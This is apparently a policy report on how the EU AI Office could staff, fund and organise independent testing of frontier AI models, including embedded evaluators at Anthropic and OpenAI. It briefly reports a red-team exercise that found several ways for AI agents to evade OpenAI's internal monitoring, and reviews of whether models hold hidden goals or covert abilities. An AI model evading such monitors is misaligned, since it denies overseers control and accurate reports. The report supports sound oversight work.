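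The contract terms matter as much as the price. A list of tests agreed in 2025 will be partly out of date by 2028, so the AI Office should pay for replacements and for a set number of days' work in the weeks before a model's release. It should also keep some tests secret from developers. SecureBio works for both the AI Office and Anthropic, which is reasonable for a specialist in a small field, but a company that has seen the tests could train its model to pass them, even by accident.

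### Evaluators inside the companies

Most contractors test a model from outside, usually near the end of its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier. Some dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, and others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. To judge either kind, an outsider has to see how the company works.

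In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluation. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive nearly the same access as employees. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto publication. The company gives its other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish.

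OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
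| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training records and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other rules on publication | Company has no veto | Information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
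| What evaluators can still disclose | Whether redactions affected important findings | How redactions, or a refusal to confirm, limit the conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, where a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. A regulator shouldn't count Goodfire as a check on the company, though it may well make the models safer.

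Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

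In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce also can't publish results about internal models, which is probably the most damaging restriction because the summer's incidents happened during training and testing. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, but the public won't.

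Companies have good reasons to redact some details, such as a training method or an unfixed security flaw. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. These are reasons to keep information from competitors and criminals, and they apply much less to a regulator that can protect secrets. The AI Office should ask for the unredacted reports, and any delay in publishing the redacted versions should have a fixed time limit.

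### What METR could and couldn't establish

Outside reviewers have more evidence for judging a developer's claims when they can test the model themselves. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that a staff survey had too few respondents and vague questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

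The next review covered a harder question, whether Anthropic was right to argue in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had missed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for METR in October. It was a document review based only on the company's internal version of the report, and they called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

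The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

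Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore find weak arguments and correct an impression left by the public evidence, but they couldn't establish whether the models had hidden goals. Their reassurance also depends on what the models can't yet do, so it will stop applying as models improve.

METR could report more when it had more access. In an exercise it described in October, one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI has since begun to monitor those of its most capable models. The exercise took about 30 person-days, half the central estimate for testing one model in one risk area.

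In November METR used private data from Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

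Readers can't check that estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible and even a safety reason to withhold them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to rely on its judgement.

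### Putting officials in the building

Governments could instead use their own staff. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

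The AI Office is still working out how to do embedded evaluation well. It will hold an online workshop in January 2027, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about who should grade the evaluators, what they should see, and when a company may redact or delay a report. The workshop is about independent evaluators, but officials would need answers to most of the same questions. The call defines embedded evaluation as employee-like access over an extended period, which would exclude Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI.

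Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. US regulators assign teams of examiners to the largest banks, where they often have desks. The examiners can read internal records, question staff and order the bank to correct problems. Senior examiners must wait a year after leaving the regulator before working for a bank they recently supervised. National banks pay fees that fund their main supervisor, but they can't choose their examiners or send them away.

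METR can publish criticism of Anthropic, but it can't order a change, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answers no, because METR lacks power over Anthropic, has too few staff, and has close social ties to the industry. METR has acknowledged those ties and shares a research centre with some AI company employees.

Supervisors who work inside a bank and have legal powers over it can also fail. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. They had found many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them in time. Officials who work in a company's offices for years may also adopt its point of view, so a regulator should rotate them.

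For the EU, mixed teams seem the best choice. An AI Office official with the legal right to ask questions could work alongside two or three contractors with the skill to run the tests. The Commission could appoint the contractors under Article 92. It is much less clear whether the Act allows a permanent presence inside a company, so the Office could begin with visits of a few weeks tied to a particular evaluation.

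### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

A buyer that knows less than the seller may not notice when the work is bad. Aircraft certification before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes shows how this can happen even at an experienced regulator.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. Boeing employees checked parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf while Boeing still paid and managed them. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to this programme, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

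Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The first version activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. The software used readings from only one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly.

The US transport department's inspector general later found that important FAA staff didn't know about the change, including certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

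An engineer didn't need rare expertise to see the danger of relying on one sensor. But the FAA had delegated so much of the work that it depended on Boeing to tell it which parts deserved attention. Boeing's checkers also had reason to be careful about what they said. A congressional investigation found that 39% of the checkers who responded to a 2016 company survey perceived undue pressure.

A regulator with good analysis can still make a bad decision. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life if Boeing didn't fix the problem. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

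The AI Office's safety unit is about the same size as the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, and it faces a similar risk if a developer changes a model after evaluators test it. The AI Office should require developers to report such changes, and its contractors should repeat a few tests on the released version.

The comparison is less fair to private evaluators on independence, because Boeing's checkers worked for Boeing, while METR's staff don't work for Anthropic. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but tightened it. A 2020 law stopped the FAA from delegating decisions on critical new design features until the agency had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react. An AI regulator could similarly approve the threat model itself before delegating the testing.

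### Who judges the evaluators

METR now has a contract to work on loss of control for the AI Office, a team inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. If it advised the Commission to act against Anthropic, it might lose access that its other work depends on. It has shown some independence, since its October and November reviews each criticised the company that had given it access. But those were public disagreements over evidence, and a recommendation that cost Anthropic a month's sales would be a harder test of that independence.

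In July 2026, the AI Office consulted 19 organisations on its plan to score evaluators. The European Commission had selected participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so many will presumably be scored under the system they helped improve. That is hard to avoid in such a small field, but the Office should set the final criteria. It could also send an evaluator a model in which Office staff had planted a hidden flaw, and see whether the evaluator found it.

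Even a fully independent evaluator needs something specific to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" because companies don't make standard claims about loss of control that outsiders can confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. METR has to decide what would count as evidence of a hidden goal, whereas an accountant can add up a company's invoices. Cotra's argument supports publishing more evidence so that other researchers can debate the methods. It is weaker for hacking, as is Rost's argument about oversight.

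Martino Lena adds that outside experts often grade companies against standards the companies chose. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. That choice is cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much safer-looking score. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices, so it can compare them. This would make contractors' reports more useful at little cost.

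*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would give private bodies a much larger role. Governments would license several of these bodies to certify developers that volunteer, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks competing bodies could adapt faster than a central regulator. He also wants the bodies to judge the whole company, since models change too often to be the basis for rules.

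Examining the whole company makes sense after the summer's incidents. Competition among certifiers is riskier, because developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient one, and victims of misuse would lose a way to claim damages. Ball proposes safeguards against certifiers competing on leniency, but officials would still have to notice when a certifier's tests were too easy, which would be hard for a government that bought certification because it had no testers.

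### Learning from contractors

The best reply to these objections is that a public body can learn from the contractors it hires. The AI Office's tender already includes joint workshops on risk models, and its sixth lot should give staff a system for running their own tests. Officials who watch FAR.AI's biologists grade a model's answers will be better at spotting a weak virology test from the next bidder.

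The contract should require contractors to hand over the test code, scoring rules and full transcripts along with the final report, and AI Office staff should be able to rerun the main tests without help. For each major evaluation, officials could repeat perhaps a tenth of the runs and ask the contractor to explain any difference in the results. The Office should also have the right to keep using the tests after the contract ends, or it will have to buy the same work again in 2028.

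If two officials in each of the five risk areas spent half their working year learning from contractors, that would take five full-time equivalents, about an eighth of the safety unit. The Office would then depend on those ten people staying long enough to use what they had learned.

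## Recruiting, paying and keeping technical staff

Officials who learn from the AI Office's contractors will help the office only while they work there, and it has had trouble hiring such people. In May 2024 the European Commission planned to employ more than 140 people there, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, counted about 85 that December. The office did not pass 140 until 2026.

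### Why the AI Office hired slowly

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, attributes the office's hiring problems to pay, procedure and nationality. Recent adverts offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax. That is a good salary for most jobs in Europe, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the EU's rigid pay scales left little room to offer more.

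Hiring took several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some applicants had accepted other jobs while they waited.

Staff also had to be EU citizens, and the office was under pressure to balance nationalities. Baneth thought balancing nationalities was an unwritten political wish rather than a rule. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a think tank, said there were very few European AI experts to choose from. Many move to the United States for the money, or prefer London or Paris to Brussels.

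The most senior jobs stayed empty longest. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and nine months later the office had neither an adviser nor a head of its safety unit. Petropoulos and Reddel had warned in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that without a well-qualified adviser the office would struggle to attract other scientists. That is plausible, since good researchers like to work with each other. But the safety unit still recruited Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AISI.

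Those three hires suggest that pay isn't the only obstacle, since some capable people will accept much less than a developer would pay them if the work matters to them and the offer arrives in time. The nationality rule may also be easier to relax than it looks, because the EU's staff rules allow exceptions for temporary and contract staff. Granting a few exceptions to people who can test models for hacking or virology capabilities would cost far less than raising everyone's salary.

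### How AISI avoided the usual procedure

The British civil service normally has to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, that it couldn't recruit that way. The people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

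The regulator responded with "class approvals". It agrees on the type of job and the selection process in advance, and AISI can then make appointments without asking about each one. AISI must hold several technical and behavioural interviews and report whom it hires. The regulator monitored the first appointments, then allowed more.

Such exceptions are fairly unusual. They accounted for 4,498 of 60,544 civil service appointments in 2024–25, or about 7%, according to the Civil Service Commission. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025) says departments can bring in specialists without competition for up to two years.

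The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments between April and October 2025. Pay Band 2 is the level of a director, who normally runs a large part of a department. Seven of the 15 were engineers or led engineers, so AISI can evidently pay good programmers as much as senior managers without making them manage a department.

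Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026) gives one example of what a director can earn elsewhere in government. AISI's adverts for technical jobs in 2025 mostly offered £65,000 to £145,000. Its non-technical jobs can pay less. For example, DSIT's *Recruitment Lead* advert offered £62,495 for a job helping AISI hire.

| | AI Office | AISI | Leading developers |
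|---|---|---|---|
| Technical pay | $55,000–120,000 (2025) | About $88,000–196,000 (2025) | Over $1 million for some staff |
| Time to hire | Several months | Faster, under approvals agreed in advance | About a week |
| Nationality | EU citizens, with possible exceptions | Nearly all, for many technical jobs | Anyone who can get a visa |

After tax, the two governments' offers are closer than they appear in the table. In Britain, a salary of £145,000 leaves about £89,000, or $120,000, after income tax and national insurance. An EU official at the top of the AI Office's range might not take home much less. AISI's advantage probably lies more in its speed and its wider choice of nationalities than in pay.

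AISI also hired well-known researchers early, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. According to Petropoulos and Reddel, within three months of its founding its staff had more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy.

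One objection to bypassing open competition is that it exists to stop ministers from hiring their friends. In the summer of 2024, the new British government drew criticism for using exceptions to appoint a few people with links to the Labour Party. AISI's arrangement guards against favouritism better than most, because candidates have to pass technical interviews and the regulator publishes the names of most senior appointees. The EU could copy this arrangement by agreeing on the conditions once for a whole group of testing jobs.

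### What turnover costs

Neither government publishes much about how long its AI specialists stay. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, according to Transformer, and Grosse-Holz had moved from AISI to the AI Office. Europe's two largest public employers of model testers are therefore competing for some of the same people.

AISI's fast hiring also creates a problem for later, because all 15 senior appointments were for 24 months. They end in about 2027 unless the government extends them or the holders win permanent jobs. Those appointed include the heads of testing and alignment and the chief information security officer. Contract staff at the Commission's headquarters can normally stay for up to six years, long enough to learn the work and teach it to someone else. Other EU bodies can offer even more security. EUSPA's *PNT System and Ground Segment Evolution Project Manager*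 (2026), an advert from the EU's space agency, offers a five-year contract that may be renewed and later made permanent.

Independent testing in four areas requires 25 technical posts. The table shows how turnover would affect the average number of fully productive people in a body of that size if each newcomer needed three months to become useful.

| Average stay | Six months to fill a post | One month to fill a post |
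|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17.5 | 21.0 |
| 4 years | 20.8 | 23.0 |

Filling posts in one month instead of six helps about as much as persuading people to stay twice as long, and a government has more control over its own hiring paperwork than over what Google offers. The table doesn't include the damage done when the only person who understands a test resigns, so longer stays are worth somewhat more than it shows.

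One way to fill posts faster is to keep a reserve list of people who have already passed the interviews. Security clearance needn't always delay a start either. According to the space agency's advert, the successful candidate can apply for clearance after signing the contract. An AI tester could begin with public models and move on to sensitive ones once cleared.

### Keeping skill after people leave

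Secondments bring in people who don't want to leave their employer for good. In June 2024 the AI Office invited applications from national experts to help with supervision and enforcement, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2024). Their home employers normally keep paying their salaries, which partly avoids the problem of EU pay scales. But the terms can be short: *Seconded National Expert* (2026), an advert for work on AI at the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), offers one year. Someone who spends three months learning the job and the last month handing it over has eight months left. Two years would be a sensible minimum for a tester, and the next expert should arrive before the previous one leaves.

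Time for research probably helps to keep staff. A scientist who only runs other people's tests falls behind her colleagues in universities and companies, and after three years she may struggle to get her next job. If she can spend a day a week on her own questions and publish the results, the public job does less harm to her career. For a staff of 25, that takes the equivalent of five full-time posts, which is expensive, though some of the research will produce tests the body needs anyway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn the institute against overstretching them by taking on jobs such as funding research.

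Shared software gives new staff less to learn. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use AISI's Inspect, so a tester who moves between them can start with familiar tools. A small institute that builds its own system has to train everyone from scratch, and could become unable to use it if two engineers leave.

Software records how to run a test but not why someone designed it that way. For each important test, staff should write down which threat it represents, what they tried before, which scores looked wrong and how they decided to count cheating. A colleague who has never run the test should then try to repeat it from the written instructions, and staff should revise them until she can.

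A body can also stay in touch with former staff. Ten people who have left for universities might agree to return for two weeks each when a worrying model appears, supplying 100 person-days. They would need up-to-date clearance and a contract signed beforehand. Former staff who have joined a developer couldn't help test its models, but they could recommend people to hire.

### Taxpayers, fees or fines

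AISI began with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations that Transformer cites. The New York Times found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement of the AI Act, as Uuk reported in October. Funding a regulator from general taxation keeps it independent of the companies, but it also lets politicians who worry about competitiveness keep the regulator small.

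The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges fees to the drug companies it regulates. Congress introduced the fees in 1992, when companies were complaining about slow reviews, and the FDA used the money to hire hundreds of reviewers. In the 2026 financial year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, and companies also paid yearly fees for approved drugs. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs and a little under half of its budget.

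In return, the FDA accepted review deadlines, and it negotiates the terms with the industry every five years before Congress renews them. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than those it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the data. If the finding is right, the deadlines did more harm than the industry's money.

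The NRC depends on fees even more. US law requires it to recover almost all its costs, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates, and in recent years fees have covered about 85% of its total budget. It charges an annual fee for each operating reactor and bills companies by the hour for reviews, at $318 an hour in 2025. At that rate, 60 person-days of testing in each of four risk areas would cost an AI developer about $610,000 per model. A large developer could easily afford that, but a university or a small company might not, so an AI fee would need an exemption for them.

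The EU already charges large online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual profit for supervision under the Digital Services Act. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in force while the Commission corrected the mistake. The AI Act contains no such fee, so the EU would have to pass new legislation to charge one, preferably with the method written into it.

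The amounts would be small for the companies that matter most. If each employee cost €150,000 a year including overheads, 160 staff would cost €24 million a year. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% of the yearly sales of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The €24 million is therefore less than 0.01% of Alphabet's yearly sales.

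Dependence on fees is a greater danger in AI than in medicines because so few companies would pay them. If five developers paid equal shares and one withdrew from Europe, the office would lose a fifth of its fee income. It might also hesitate to restrict the model of a company that pays its salaries. The EU could reduce both risks by setting total fees in its budget, dividing them among developers by sales, and covering any shortfall with public money. It should not promise faster or friendlier reviews in return. Under another useful rule in US drug law, the FDA can collect fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a minimum.

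Fines are a poor way to fund salaries. They arrive years after an investigation starts, if at all, and a regulator that depended on them would run short of money whenever companies followed the rules. EU fines normally go into the general budget, and it makes sense to leave them there.

### Where the figures of 160 and 200 come from

In September 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to increase its enforcement team from 36 to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech summary. Christoph had already reported in May that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Neither account explains where the figure of 160 comes from.

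Voss had earlier asked, in December 2024, for more than 200 people across the AI Office's compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. He supported this figure by pointing out that the Commission had promised 200 for enforcing the Digital Services Act, and that Britain's institute already had more than 150 without a law to enforce. These comparisons show that such a team is affordable, but not that the work requires it. The Digital Services Act covers online shops and social networks, and much of the British institute's work is research that a regulator doesn't have to do.

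The workload estimates give a rough check on the figures of 160 and 200 staff. Four areas need 25 technical people, which implies a total of about 70 at AISI's ratio of technical to other staff. If every workload assumption is set to its highest value, and test writers and engineers are added for a fifth area, the technical staff rise to about 68 and the total to about 190. So 160 is within the range and 200 is slightly above it. A regulator needs more lawyers and investigators than AISI does, which supports the larger figures, but contractors and AI agents could reduce the number of staff needed.

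The roles of the 160 staff also matter. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined staff of 71 for the two units. The 36 in the letter appears to cover only the safety unit, so the increase to 160 could be from 36 or from 71, depending on which jobs the signatories meant. An office could also reach 160 by hiring mostly lawyers and still be unable to check a virology test. Campaigners would do better to ask for a specific number of testers in each risk area.

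If the roughly 40 contract posts expected in 2027 are all additional and the Commission fills them, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of that year. Fortune (2026) reported in July that 38 people were joining the office to monitor companies, but these may be the same posts. Growing from 111 to 160 by the end of 2030 would take 49 more people, or about 16 a year. But if people stay four years on average, around 34 will also leave each year, so the office would have to hire about 50 a year. At that rate, slow hiring procedures would be a serious obstacle even with a generous budget.

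Some of the AI Office's new staff will do work other than testing frontier models. The office planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. Christoph expected the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, to make the office responsible for many AI systems as well as the models inside them. The office could therefore grow without having more time to test frontier models.

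The Commission shouldn't wait until 2030 for the testers. It could make them its first 25 new appointments and add lawyers as cases arise, since competent lawyers are much easier to find.

### What a panel adds to the staff

The scientific panel can include experts the AI Office could probably never employ. A professor with a permanent post, a laboratory and children at school in Tübingen won't move to Brussels for a contract that ends after six years, but she may work for the panel ten days a year. The panel can also include people whose nationality would normally disqualify them from a job at the office, such as its American and British members.

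Panel members could also help with recruitment. An office without a virologist can't easily tell whether a candidate virologist is good or just confident, so a biologist on the panel could spend two days interviewing the final candidates. She would have to withdraw if one of them was her former student.

The panel keeps very little of what it learns. Its 60 members work in different places, only three see the confidential files for a task, and they have no shared test system where their work could accumulate. Their first terms all end around the start of June 2028. The Commission would be wise to decide on renewals well before then and to stagger later terms so that about half the members always have some experience.

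Permanent staff therefore have to learn from the members while they work. The AI Office could assign one technical official to each rapporteur, from the first reading of the evidence to the final opinion. The official would record the reasons for each judgement and build and run any test the opinion recommends. If this took ten days for each of 12 tasks a year, it would take 120 person-days, or just over half a full-time equivalent. The official should also write instructions for a successor, in case the official leaves to work for a developer.
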